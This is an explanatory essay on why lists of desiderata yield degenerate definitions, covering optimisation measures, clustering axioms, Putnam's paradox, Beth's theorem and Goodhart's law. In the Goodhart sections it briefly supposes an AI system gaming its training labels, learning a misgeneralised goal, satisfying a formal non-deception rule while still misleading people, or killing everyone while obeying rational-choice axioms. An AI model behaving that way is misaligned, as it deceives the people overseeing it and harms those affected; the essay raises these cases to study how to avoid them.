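1. By convex-linearity, the score of any gamble is the average of the scores for getting each outcome for certain. So three numbers, s(bad), s(good) and s(best), determine everything.
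2. A gamble with a 3/4 chance of best and a 1/4 chance of bad has an expected utility of 3, the same as getting good for certain. The two must also have the same score. If the gamble scored less, one could raise its chance of best by a tiny amount. Strict monotonicity would then put it above good, although its score had hardly moved. The same argument in reverse shows that it can't score more.
3. Hence s(good) = ¾·s(best) + ¼·s(bad). The scores are spaced in the same proportions as the utilities, so each score equals a·u + b, where a is positive.
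4. Leaving the default unchanged has to score 0, which fixes b. The result is OP(p, q, u) = a·(EU(q) − EU(p)).

The factor *a* can depend on *p* and *u* but not on the action. The two invariance requirements restrict it a little further, since doubling every utility must halve *a*. Any positive factor that varies continuously and meets these conditions will do. MacDermott and his co-author prove this for any finite number of outcomes, using von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that utility functions are unique up to unit and zero point.

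So the score is the gain in expected utility over the default, measured in some unit, which can be the range of the utilities (the best minus the worst). In the example, the default expected utility is 7/3 and the range is 4. Getting the good outcome for certain scores (3 − 7/3)/4 = 1/6. An even gamble between the best and bad outcomes has an expected utility of 2, so it scores (2 − 7/3)/4 = −1/12.

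The post's sample formula divides by the difference in utility between two outcomes chosen in advance. This works only for people who prefer the first outcome. For anyone who prefers the second, the divisor is negative, so worse actions get higher scores, and for anyone indifferent, the divisor is zero. Dividing by the range of utilities avoids both problems as long as some outcome is better than another.

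Yudkowsky's measure ranks the two actions in the opposite order. The default probability of doing at least as well as the good outcome is 2/3, so getting that outcome for certain scores 0.585 bits. The best outcome scores 1.585 bits and the bad one 0, so the even gamble between them averages 0.792 bits. The gamble therefore scores higher, even though it leaves the person worse off, on average, than doing nothing.

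A different unit would change the scores but not how they compare. If we divide by the standard deviation of the three utilities (1.70), the scores become 0.39 and −0.20. The first is still positive and twice the size of the second. A well-chosen unit might give a new way to compare people with different goals or starting points, and *Optimisation Measures* leaves that possibility open. It calls the theorem only moderately strong evidence that nothing satisfying the first six desiderata can satisfy the seventh. But for one person with one goal and one starting point, every measure that satisfies the first six ranks actions exactly as expected utility does.

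Two other approaches also failed, because their scores change when the utilities are shifted or rescaled. In 2012, Altair had tentatively suggested a measure that, adapted to this setting, divides the gain by the size of the default expected utility. Getting good for certain scores 2/7, but adding 10 to every utility, which changes nobody's choices, reduces the score to 2/37. John Wentworth had shown that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the length of a description in bits, which resembles the measure MacDermott wanted. However, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that one action beats another by exactly as many of these bits as units of expected utility, so doubling the utilities doubles the score.

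The six desiderata led to a gain in expected utility, which is an unusual degenerate answer because it isn't trivial. It distinguishes good actions from bad ones and is closely related to optimisation. It is degenerate only because the people asking already had that concept and wanted a different one.

### A contradiction nobody intended

Nothing satisfies the whole list if it is read literally. The post allows any function from outcomes to numbers as a utility function, including one that gives every outcome the same utility.

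If we multiply the utilities 0, 3 and 4 by 1/10, 1/100 and so on, scale invariance keeps the score for getting the good outcome for certain the same. That score is positive, because the good outcome is better than the default, which scores 0. But the utilities approach 0, 0 and 0, where no action changes expected utility, so the score there must be 0. Continuity does not allow a score that stays at, say, 1/6 to jump to 0 at the limit, so the requirements contradict each other.

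Excluding constant utility functions solves the problem. They describe someone who doesn't care what happens, so a measure of optimisation doesn't need to cover them. Without them, the gain in expected utility divided by the range satisfies all six formal desiderata, and the theorem holds as intended.

A researcher would make this correction without much thought, but dropping continuity, scale invariance or strict monotonicity would also restore consistency, and logically all these repairs are equally good. If scale invariance is dropped, the plain gain EU(q) − EU(p) meets the other five requirements even for constant functions. A measure that gives every action a score of 0 meets every requirement except strict monotonicity.

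### Charging only for necessary disturbance

MacDermott and his co-author considered giving up convex-linearity and keeping the other five requirements. They took the idea from Scott Garrabrant, who suggested starting with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's preferences. The amount of optimisation is then the smallest disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good. For example, if someone overturns all the furniture to find a pen, only the smallest disturbance needed to find the pen counts as optimisation.

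As the measure of disturbance they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

KL(p ‖ r) = Σ p(x)·log₂(p(x)/r(x)), summed over all outcomes x.

KL(p ‖ r) is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as r makes outcomes unlikely that p makes likely. Here p is the default distribution over outcomes, and q is the distribution that results from the action. If the action raises expected utility, its score is the smallest KL(p ‖ r) among all distributions r with EU(r) ≥ EU(q). If it lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and its size is the smallest KL(q ‖ r) among all r with EU(r) ≥ EU(p). This is the smallest disturbance needed to get back to a result as good as the default.

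The smallest change to the default distribution that gives an expected utility of 3 assigns the bad, good and best outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. This distribution is 0.138 bits away from the default, so getting the good outcome for certain scores 0.138. The even gamble between best and bad scores −0.020, because shifting its odds from 50–50 to 7–5 in favour of best would bring expected utility back to 7/3.

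Convex-linearity fails badly here. Getting the best outcome for certain has an infinite score, because the only distribution that does as well gives zero probability to outcomes the default allows. Averaging would then give the even gamble an infinite score instead of −0.020. *Optimisation Measures* describes the proposal as interesting and not obviously weird, and says that the loss matters little to anyone who wasn't attached to the comparison with information theory. Whether an infinite score for a guaranteed best outcome is weird seems debatable. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same outcome 1.585 bits.

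Dropping convex-linearity also leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, because strict monotonicity alone forces it to follow expected utility. One commenter under the post objected to this with the example of someone who wants to maximise income and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, but the commenter asked why the robbery should therefore count as less optimisation. Someone conceded in reply that it is reasonable to measure how hard a result is to achieve instead of how desirable it is, but also gave the opposite intuition, that one may want to credit only *useful* optimisation and not a difficult crime that earns little.

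"Optimisation" seems to cover two concepts here, overcoming difficulty and getting more of what one wants. Under the first, strict monotonicity and the requirement of zero for unchanged expected utility are both mistakes. Under the second, both are nearly unavoidable, so the theorem is a problem for defining optimisation. The list of requirements was written without settling which concept was intended. Hempel's assumptions about confirmation similarly mixed two ideas until Carnap separated them.

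None of the seven desiderata concerns where the default distribution comes from, although all these measures depend heavily on it. If a taco has a default probability of 1/2 in Berkeley and 1/1,024 in a desert, and nothing better is available, getting one scores 1 bit in Berkeley and 10 in the desert under Yudkowsky's measure, which seems right. But a commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding those probabilities is practically the whole problem, since it requires already knowing which results are hard to bring about.

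MacDermott's later paper with Fox and colleagues, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), measures how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing some goal predicts its behaviour, rather than scoring results. In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Giving each direction a probability of one half yields an average log probability of −0.69. The best prediction based on the mouse wanting the cheese, allowing for some incompetence, yields −0.50. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69.

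Multiplying the utilities by a positive number still doesn't change the score. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is, and this violates strict monotonicity. The score also violates continuity, because it stays at 0.19 as the value of the cheese shrinks, then falls to 0 once the cheese is worth nothing. MacDermott and colleagues require neither property. They require instead that random behaviour score lowest, that uniquely optimal behaviour score highest, and that no system count as pursuing a goal it cannot affect. These desiderata suit a measure of how unlikely success or failure is to be an accident, and the earlier theorem doesn't apply to them.

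### Three requirements for sorting things into groups

Clustering means dividing data into groups so that points in the same group are close together and points in different groups are far apart. Biologists do it with DNA sequences and shops with customers, and there are dozens of methods, which often disagree. Jon Kleinberg, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002), wanted to reason about the task without committing to any of them. A clustering function, in his terms, takes the distances between all pairs of points and returns a partition, which assigns every point to exactly one group. He considered three requirements:

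- *Scale-invariance.* Multiplying all the distances by the same positive number doesn't change the partition.
- *Richness.* For every possible partition there are some distances for which the function returns it.
- *Consistency.* If distances within the groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between the groups grow or stay the same, the function still returns the same partition.

Scale-invariance means that switching from kilometres to miles has no effect. Consistency expresses the idea that strengthening the evidence for a grouping shouldn't overturn it. *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (Zadeh and Ben-David, 2012) shows that a method that returns the same partition for all data meets both requirements. Richness excludes this trivial method.

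No function meets all three requirements. With two points, there is only one distance, and scale-invariance makes its size irrelevant. The function therefore always gives the same answer, which violates richness. The proof for more than two points also uses consistency. Suppose a function meets all three requirements for four villages, A, B, C and D.

1. By richness, some distances make the function put all four villages in one group. By consistency, it still does so if the distances shrink. So there is some length, say 1 kilometre, such that it returns a single group whenever no two villages are more than 1 kilometre apart.
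2. By richness, some other distances make it return two groups, AB and CD. By consistency, it still does so if the villages in each pair move closer together and the pairs move further apart. So there are two lengths, say 1 and 10 kilometres, such that it returns AB and CD whenever the villages in each pair are at most 1 kilometre apart and all other distances are at least 10.
3. Now place A and B 100 metres apart, C and D 100 metres apart, and make every other distance 1 kilometre. No distance is more than 1 kilometre, so the function returns a single group.
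4. Multiply everything by 10. The villages in each pair are now 1 kilometre apart and all other distances are 10 kilometres, so the function returns AB and CD. But scale-invariance requires the same answer as in step 3.

The same holds for other lengths if the pairs are close enough together. Kleinberg's full theorem is that a scale-invariant and consistent function can never return both a partition and another made by splitting some of its groups. He also showed that any collection of partitions without such a pair is the exact set of outputs of some scale-invariant and consistent function.

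Any two of the requirements are compatible. Kleinberg showed this with single-linkage, a method that joins the closest points first until a stopping rule applies. Stopping at a fixed number of groups violates only richness. Joining all points within a fixed distance of each other violates only scale-invariance. Making that distance a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data violates only consistency.

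Many researchers blame the consistency requirement. It allows distances within a group to shrink unevenly, so one group can turn into two tight clumps, as in step 3, and the function must still return them as one group. *Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad et al., 2018) points out that the natural answer is then one more group than before. Kleinberg proved that k-means and k-median, two widely used methods that assign points to their nearest centre, violate consistency when there are enough points. Since people were already happy with these methods, this seems to count more against the requirement than against the methods.

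*How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) argues that richness makes clusterings hard to learn and causes the conflict with consistency. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) argues that consistency is self-contradictory even without the other requirements, and proposes a narrower version of it.

### Grading a grouping instead of choosing one

Ackerman and Ben-David argued in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008) that the contradiction came mostly from Kleinberg's choice of what to define. They kept his ideas but applied them to a *quality measure*, a function that takes the data and a proposed partition and scores the partition's quality.

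Scale-invariance and richness carry over almost unchanged. Richness requires every partition to be the best one for some distances, except the partition that puts everything in one group and the one that puts every point in its own. The restated consistency requirement is that shrinking distances within a partition's groups and stretching distances between them must not worsen that partition's score. Another partition's score may improve by more and make it the best, which Kleinberg's version doesn't allow. If the villages form two tight clumps, the single large group can keep its score while the pairs overtake it.

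To prove that the new list is consistent, Ackerman and Ben-David gave a measure that satisfies it. One point in each group serves as its centre, and every other point gets a ratio, its distance to the nearest centre divided by its distance to the second nearest. The measure is the average of these ratios, with the centres chosen to make it as small as possible, and a lower value is better. For the villages in step 3, grouped as AB and CD, each village that isn't a centre is 100 metres from its own centre and 1 kilometre from the other, so the average is 0.1. Multiplying all distances by 10 leaves it at 0.1, and moving C and D to 50 metres apart improves it to 0.075.

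But other measures also met all three requirements. One of them gives this average if two particular points, such as A and B, are in the same group, and twice the average if they aren't. It favours these points only because of their names. Ackerman and Ben-David therefore added a fourth requirement, that swapping points without changing any distances must not affect the score.

One normally checks a set of axioms by asking whether it covers everything it should and nothing else, which requires an independent definition of the subject. Clustering has no such definition, so they settled for a weaker test, in which recognised examples of good measures should pass and clear examples of bad ones should fail. They openly acknowledged that they added the fourth axiom because they had come up with a measure that satisfied the other axioms and could see that it shouldn't have.

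Their switch from clustering functions to quality measures avoids Kleinberg's consistency requirement without satisfying it. Someone who uses a quality measure to pick the best partition of four or more points has a clustering function again. That function is scale-invariant and can return both a partition and a finer version of it, so by Kleinberg's theorem it isn't consistent in his sense. This will not bother people who think his consistency requirement was wrong.

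### From no answers to too many

Another way to remove the conflict is to replace Kleinberg's partition with a hierarchy, in which groups can contain smaller groups. The four villages can then form one large group that contains the groups AB and CD, so nobody has to choose between the large group and the two smaller ones. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) restated the three requirements for hierarchies, added a fourth, that the names of the points must not matter, and proved that uncountably many methods satisfy all four.

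Some of the methods group almost nothing. One family counts a set of points as a group only if the largest distance within the set is less than a fixed fraction of the smallest distance from the set to any other point. These methods meet the requirements for any fraction between 0 and 1, however small. If the fraction is one millionth, two houses a metre apart form a group only if the next house is more than 1,000 kilometres away. On practically any real map, the only groups this method finds are the whole map and the single houses.

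Richness requires each partition to appear for at least some distances, so a method that never finds any groups other than the whole set and the single points breaks it. But a method can meet this requirement with distances that never occur in practice. Kuroda and colleagues show that, for any given data, the whole set and the single points are the only groups on which all methods that meet the requirements agree. Any finite number of these methods do agree about groups that are far enough apart, but how far depends on the methods. Kuroda and colleagues leave open which further requirements would usefully narrow the set of methods.

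Zadeh and Ben-David started from a different repair and did narrow the choice to one method. They let the user specify the number of groups, k, and required only that every partition into k groups be possible. Single-linkage then meets Kleinberg's requirements, but so does a method that minimises the total distance between points in the same group. To leave only single-linkage, they added two more requirements. The method may compare distances but not do arithmetic with them, and it must depend only on the links in the shortest network connecting all the points.

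They declined to call the second of these an axiom because they didn't expect every good clustering method to have it. It suits data in which each item may be a slightly altered copy of another, such as repeatedly copied folk tales. Two very different versions of a tale then belong together if a chain of close copies connects them. When dividing a city's addresses among delivery vans, such a chain would be a poor reason to put the addresses at its two ends in the same round.

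### Deciding what to give up

An impossibility proof shows that a set of requirements cannot all be met, but not which one to give up. Kleinberg's theorem, for example, shows that no clustering function can satisfy scale-invariance, richness and consistency together. Any two of the three can be met, but if richness is dropped, a function that puts everything in one group regardless of the data meets the other two. Removing as few requirements as possible therefore does not rule out degenerate definitions.

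Kleinberg considered weakening a requirement instead of dropping it, by letting a function split its groups further when distances within them shrink. No function can satisfy this version together with scale-invariance and full richness, but some can if they never have to put every point in its own group. One of them joins every pair of points whose distance is at most twice the smallest distance in the data. Kleinberg called the excluded partition trivial and found this impossibility less interesting than his main one.

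He is surely right for many purposes, but a hospital that clusters its records to find patients entered twice hopes to find that every record is a different person. A function that always joins at least the two closest records would report a duplicate even if there were none. Zadeh and Ben-David ask for the number of groups in advance, which wouldn't help the hospital because that number is what it wants to find out. Their approach could work for a delivery company with five vans, which knows the number from the start.

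Another response is to use the properties to describe how clustering methods differ, rather than require every method to satisfy all of them. Kleinberg suggested this himself, and Zadeh and Ben-David's comparison of methods is a start. Users can then choose which properties to require. This avoids the contradiction but gives up on defining clustering.

The most drastic conclusion is that the concept is incoherent. Kleinberg's theorem doesn't support that conclusion about clustering, because it shows only that three particular conditions can't all hold for one kind of function. Ackerman and Ben-David report that people often read the theorem as a proof that nobody can define clustering, and they reject that reading. To show that the concept is incoherent, one would have to argue that anyone who gave up one of the conditions would no longer be talking about clustering, which is hard to believe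 given how many researchers willingly give up consistency. For optimisation, the argument over the robbery makes it more plausible that one word covers two ideas, each of which could have a coherent definition.

A proof assistant could list every combination of requirements whose removal resolves a contradiction, and might even find the all-zero measure or the constant partition that some of these repairs allow. Choosing one repair over another would still require a reason. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* asked which requirements besides convex-linearity could be dropped. The reply was that invariance should definitely stay, while strict monotonicity and the requirement that the measure be zero when expected utility is unchanged could probably be dropped, but only with "a conceptual argument about what you want OP to measure".

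## Why a search for definitions tends to find degenerate ones

Most lists of desiderata can be met by too many definitions. Suppose a concept comes up in ten kinds of case, and the desiderata settle whether it applies in six of them. A definition can treat each of the other four either way, so 2⁴ = 16 classifications meet the list, and only one of them is intended. Someone who picks one of these at random has a 1 in 16 chance of getting the right one, even though every item on the list is correct. In practice the odds may be worse, because people and programs tend to find short, easily checked definitions first and to stop at the first one that meets the list.

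### Any structure fits any collection

In 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that people can know only the structure of the world beyond their perceptions, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts but not what the parts or relations are like. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing.

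Newman's paper includes a society of four people whose acquaintance forms a ring: A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A. The statement that some relation connects these four in a ring is equally true of a spoon, a tax return, Mont Blanc and the number seven. We can define a relation that holds between the spoon and the tax return, the tax return and Mont Blanc, and so on round the ring, so we learn nothing from the statement except how many things there are.

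Newman argued that a relation can't be ruled out as unreal just because it looks like an arbitrary list of pairs. His example has four objects called a, α, β and γ, and a relation that holds only between a and each of the other three. "Is named in a different alphabet from" picks out exactly the same pairs. Requiring the relation to be important wouldn't help, because nobody can compare the importance of relations when all they know is what each one connects. Newman thought that any attempt to exclude the unwanted relations one by one was bound to fail. Ackerman and Ben-David's fourth axiom for clustering was a repair of this kind.

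Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the objection. If every term in a theory stands for "some relation or other", only a claim about the number of things remains. If the theory singles out a particular structure and leaves open only which objects occupy which places, it is far from trivial. So whether a list of desiderata is trivial to satisfy depends largely on whether its words already have meanings.

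### Swapping the chess player and the rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam applied the same freedom to language. Imagine a world containing only a chess player, a thermostat and a rock, in which the player controls the thermostat and nothing else controls anything. Someone offers three desiderata for "agent":

- Exactly one thing is an agent.
- Every agent controls something.
- Nothing controls an agent.

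All three desiderata are true when "agent" applies to the chess player. They remain true if we swap the player and the rock throughout, so that "agent" applies to the rock and "controls" holds between the rock and the thermostat. Every other true sentence in this small vocabulary also remains true, because the swap makes the same change to what "agent" and "controls" apply to.

Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, recount Putnam's own example, which reinterprets "A cat is on a mat". "Cat*" refers to cherries if some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, to cats if some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, and to quarks otherwise. With a matching definition of "mat*", the sentence "A cat* is on a mat*" is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original. Putnam, who didn't believe that "cat" might mean cherries, used the absurdity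 to argue against metaphysical realism, according to which even an ideal theory of the world could turn out to be false.

In *Putnam's Paradox*, David Lewis (1984) agreed that if all words got their meanings at once from the theory that contains them, almost any world would make almost any theory true. But people usually introduce new words using old ones. When a detective uses "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, "murder" already has a meaning, and the name refers to someone if there is a suitable culprit. Likewise, if "controls" keeps its ordinary meaning, the rock is no longer an agent, because it controls nothing. Researchers who try to define "agent", "goal" and "world model" in terms of one another have fewer words with settled meanings to rule out such cases.

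Something must still fix the meanings of the old words. Lewis favoured G. H. Merrill's proposal that words can refer only to things and classes whose boundaries follow real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis treated this naturalness as a matter of degree. The class of silver things is more natural than the class of metal things, which is more natural than the class of green things. All three are far more natural than the class of "grue" things, which in one version are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. The best interpretation of a theory makes as much of it true as possible while using classes that are as natural as possible.

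Adding "agents form a natural class" to the list of desiderata does not by itself rule out degenerate definitions. Putnam's objection to moves like this was that the new sentence is only more theory, so a reinterpretation can change the meaning of "natural" too. Lewis replied that the interpretation itself has to use natural classes, and that making a sentence about natural classes come out true is not enough. For people looking for a definition, this means that someone who can recognise naturalness has to use it to filter the candidates. This leaves open whether such a filter could replace knowledge of what people meant.

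The filter removes cherries, but when two candidates are both natural, it leaves both. Lewis accepted that some words refer equally to two things, and gave Hartry Field's example of "mass" as Newton used it. Relativity theory has two quantities that fit, one that grows with an object's speed and one that doesn't. The two distances between ports are a similar case.

### An exact test of whether a list is enough

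In 1900 the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa described a way to show that a list of requirements does not determine a concept. The method is to hold the meanings of all the other words fixed and try to change what the new word applies to while still meeting every requirement. If this is possible, the requirements do not imply any definition of the new word in terms of the others.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are standing in a queue in that order. We know who is next to whom, and want to define "is in front of" with these desiderata:

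- Of any two people, exactly one is in front of the other.
- If x is in front of y and y is in front of z, then x is in front of z.
- If two people are next to each other, nobody comes between them in the order.

The order Ann, Ben, Cal meets all three, and so does the reverse order, Cal, Ben, Ann. The same people are next to each other in both orders, so by Padoa's method the list doesn't fix the meaning of "is in front of".

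If we add "nobody is in front of Ann", only the first order is left. The Dutch logician Evert Beth proved in 1953 that if a list in first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some") never allows two different interpretations of the new word once the other words are fixed, then the list implies an explicit definition of the new word in terms of the others. For this queue, one such definition is that x is in front of y if y is not Ann and either x is Ann, or x is next to Ann and y is not next to Ann.

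Beth's theorem requires the conditions to determine the concept in infinite situations as well as finite ones. Suppose a rule for finite queues leaves the first person unmarked and marks everyone else exactly when the person just ahead is unmarked. The rule determines that every second person is marked, yet no first-order formula that uses only "is in front of" picks out these people in queues of every finite length. The theorem doesn't apply because in an infinite queue that includes a stretch without a first person, the rule allows two ways to place the marks in that stretch.

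John Wentworth uses a looser version of the same test. He compares desiderata to equations and a definition to their solution, an analogy he credits to the alignment researcher Adam Shimi. If many definitions satisfy the desiderata, there is little reason to expect that the one somebody chose matches the intended concept. Even if only one definition satisfies them, it can miss the concept, as happened when the desiderata for measuring optimisation led back to expected utility.

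### Short definitions come first

Suppose a program looks for a definition of distance between places on Earth by trying formulas from the shortest to the longest. It will probably reach the discrete metric ("0 if the places are the same, otherwise 1") long before the formula for the shortest route over the surface, which needs the Earth's radius, two latitudes, a difference in longitude and several trigonometric functions. A program that looks for short proofs also favors the discrete metric, because proving the triangle inequality takes two easy cases for the discrete metric and some spherical geometry for the surface distance.

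Trivial definitions easily satisfy many desiderata because many require that something stay the same or that something follow from a condition. A constant score never changes, and a concept that applies to nothing meets every conditional requirement vacuously. Only a requirement that some cases differ, such as that better actions score higher, can exclude these definitions. Even that kind of requirement can be easy to meet. For example, if some things must be agents and others not, a definition can label one arbitrary object as the only agent.

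A preference for short definitions also excludes many degenerate definitions, because they are long. A table of random distances between 1,000 towns contains 499,500 numbers, and "cat*" takes more words to define than "cat". The preference therefore removes the patchwork definitions that worried Newman and Putnam, but it makes the search find trivial ones sooner. It does the most harm when the intended concept is complicated, so there is good reason to rank simplicity below the other criteria, as Carnap did.

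The strength of the bias depends on the language in which candidate definitions are written. In mapping software with a built-in function for surface distance, the right definition may be as short as the trivial one. But that function exists only because someone had already identified surface distance as worth naming, and researchers looking for a definition of agency have no such function.

### Stopping when the list is met

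If two definitions satisfy all the stated desiderata but disagree with each other, the list of desiderata is incomplete, but a searcher who stops after finding the first definition won't discover this.

Shimi has described doing this himself. He came to alignment research with a doctorate in theoretical computer science, which has systematic ways to check a solution. His informal arguments about concepts were less dependable. One that had seemed clear would later look doubtful, or a colleague would find a weak step. Mathematics felt more like real work, so he was tempted to write down a formula quickly and study its properties. He was so relieved to be working formally again that he didn't check properly whether the formula matched the idea. His example is his attempt to define goal-directedness from a system's behaviour, where Wentworth pointed out the problem. Shimi had also argued at length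 that he didn't need to consider what the concept was for, but later decided he was wrong.

Shimi thinks mathematicians' standards make it more tempting to accept a formula that misses the intended concept. By those standards, an elegant formula that leaves out a crucial detail looks better than a clumsy one that keeps it, and a very general formula looks better than one that covers only the cases that matter. He advises researchers not to get attached to any formula, to look for examples that break it, and to keep returning to the intuitions and uses that motivated it. Wentworth recommends starting with at least three uses that are as different as possible, then trying to find one definition that serves them all. Shimi adds that researchers from philosophy or the social sciences may need the opposite advice, to try more mathematics. Shimi's account explains how the mistake can happen, but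 it is one person's recollection, so it can't show how often it does.

A whole field can have a similar problem even if its members keep looking for counterexamples. Philosophers have long tried to define *actual causation*, the relation between a particular event and whatever caused it. The obvious definition is that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. This fails when two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock gets there first, because that rock broke the bottle even though the other would have broken it anyway. Philosophers revise the definition to handle the example, someone thinks of another, and they revise it again.

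In *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay* (2010), Clark Glymour and colleagues objected that debates about actual causation rely on intuitions about a tiny fraction of the possible examples. They also argued that cases with more causes raise new puzzles, so cases with few causes are not representative.

If an effect depends on n possible causes, and the effect and each cause are either present or absent, 2^(2ⁿ) rules could connect them. There are 16 such rules for two causes, 65,536 for four and more than 4 billion for five. Many are the same rule with the causes renamed or "present" and "absent" exchanged. Counting these only once leaves 222 rules for four causes and 616,126 for five, and neither figure includes chains of intermediate events. A definition that handles a few dozen well-known stories could still fail in almost any other case. Glymour and colleagues concluded that the usual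 method would not find a correct account, though not that such an account is impossible.

### Is this Goodhart's law?

The tendency to find degenerate definitions appears to be an instance of Goodhart's law, since a list of desiderata is a proxy for the intended concept. Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) argues for this view and explains how a definition might avoid the problem.

The essay illustrates the law with a story about a Soviet factory. When planners rewarded it for the number of nails, it made tiny, useless ones, and when they rewarded it for weight, it made nails like lumps of steel. Wentworth expects similar trouble if people label outcomes as good or bad and train a powerful AI system on the labels. The system might learn to produce what looks good to the labellers, or learn a goal that matches their labels only in situations like those in training. Both flaws can seem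 minor until the system optimises hard. Wentworth thinks it is wrong to conclude, as many people do, that every measure eventually fails in this way.

His counterexample is a secure device that gives off a faint radio signal. To guard against eavesdroppers, the engineers design it to have zero correlation between the radio signal and the signals inside it. But correlation measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and a clever eavesdropper finds another pattern that connects the signals.

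For example, suppose a secret bit B is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If B is 0, the radio signal R is −1 or 1, and if B is 1, R is −2 or 2. In both cases the sign is random.

| R | B | Probability | R × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| −2 | 1 | 1/4 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |

The signal R averages 0, the secret bit B averages 1/2 and their product R × B averages 0. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which is 0 − 0 × 1/2 = 0, so the correlation is also zero. But an eavesdropper can read the entire message by squaring the signal, which gives 1 when the bit is 0 and 4 when it is 1.

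*Mutual information*, which Claude Shannon introduced, detects the leak:

I(R; B) = Σ p(r, b)·log₂[p(r, b) / (p(r)·p(b))], summed over all possible pairs.

Each of the four pairs contributes 1/4 × log₂[(1/4) / (1/4 × 1/2)] = 1/4 bit, so the total is 1 bit, which is all the information in the secret.

The engineers could strengthen their first requirement by demanding that R² also have zero correlation with B, then R³, and so on. If they demanded zero correlation between every function of R and every function of B, the requirement would be equivalent to zero mutual information. Then p(r, b) always equals p(r)·p(b), so learning R doesn't change the probabilities for B. An eavesdropper with only the radio signal can't do better than guess, whatever calculations they try.

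Wentworth calls a formulation that holds up under this kind of pressure a "True Name". In his view, the real test of a formula is whether proofs and experiments show that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect of the concept. He expects True Names to turn up in many different settings, an idea he later developed in his work on "natural latents".

One reader objected that no real device achieves exactly zero mutual information. Wentworth answered that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. Suppose a proxy is always within 1 point of the true value, and the best available option is truly worth 100. That option scores at least 99 on the proxy, so the option with the highest proxy score also scores at least 99 and is truly worth at least 98. Optimising the proxy therefore loses at most 2 points. A large loss is possible only if the proxy is far from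 the true value for some option.

The two distances between ports fit this description. The straight line through the Earth is only about a metre shorter than the surface route for ports 100 kilometres apart, but about 7,300 kilometres shorter for ports on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who tested the straight-line distance only on local ferry routes would not notice that it was the wrong one.

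### A list is not a score

Most examples of Goodhart's law involve a proxy that can always be increased, such as the number of nails a factory makes, but a definition either meets a list of desiderata or doesn't.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example of what can happen when we maximise a score that omits something we care about. Suppose we care about the total of happiness x and beauty y, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. The highest possible total is about 6.64, with x and y both about 3.32. If we can measure only happiness and we maximise that, x rises to about 4.25 and y falls to 0. The total is then 4.25, less than the 6 we would have had if we had started with 3 of each and changed nothing. Neth discusses a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell which implies that in models like this, maximising the proxy drives every feature it leaves out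 to its lowest possible value.

When a definition only has to meet a list of desiderata, a harder search doesn't make the result worse, contrary to what Goodhart's law would lead us to expect. In the example with ten kinds of case, a randomly chosen definition that meets the list is wrong 15 times out of 16, whether the searcher has looked at twenty candidates or a million. A harder search could even help someone who collects several such definitions and compares them. Underdetermination can therefore produce the wrong definition without any optimisation pressure.

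The pressure returns if the searcher ranks the definitions that satisfy the list. If shorter definitions rank higher, the top one tends to leave out any content the list doesn't require, because that content would make it longer. The discrete metric leaves out all of geography for this reason. Pressure also returns when people use the definition. In the radio example, the eavesdropper starts work only after the engineers have settled on zero correlation. Similarly, an AI system trained not to "deceive" anyone, according to some formula, might find behaviour that satisfies the formula but still misleads people.

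Neth also notes that leaving something out of a list of desiderata is harmful only if the omission matters, which is why Kuratowski's bizarre definition of an ordered pair does no damage. But the axioms of rational choice, a list Neth considers, omit nearly everything important. An AI system could obey all of them and still kill everyone, because they don't restrict its aims.

### How robust is mutual information?

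Several readers of Wentworth's work have questioned whether mutual information is as safe as he suggests. One pointed out that two signals can reveal a secret together even if neither reveals anything alone. Suppose a device's power use is a random bit, and its radio signal is 1 exactly when the secret bit and the power bit differ. Each signal has zero mutual information with the secret, but an eavesdropper who observes a radio signal of 1 and a power bit of 0 knows that the secret bit is 1. The definition still holds, since Wentworth's claim concerned only what leaks by radio, but engineers have to apply it to everything an adversary can observe at once.

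Mutual information is also hard to measure. If two people each flip a fair coin three times and both get heads, heads, tails, the mutual information calculated from those flips alone is 0.92 bits, even though the coins are independent. No finite set of measurements can confirm that the true value is zero. Engineers can partly avoid this problem because they know how the device works, and because a thick enough lead wall will reduce the leak below any level they care about.

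A more serious objection is that mutual information doesn't account for how much computation it takes to extract information. With public-key encryption, the encrypted message and the public key together determine the original message, so they contain all the information in it, yet no eavesdropper with a realistic computer is supposed to be able to extract it. Engineers who insisted on zero mutual information would have to reject much of the encryption that people rely on. If the intended concept is what a real eavesdropper can find out, the requirement should be stricter than zero correlation but looser than zero mutual information.

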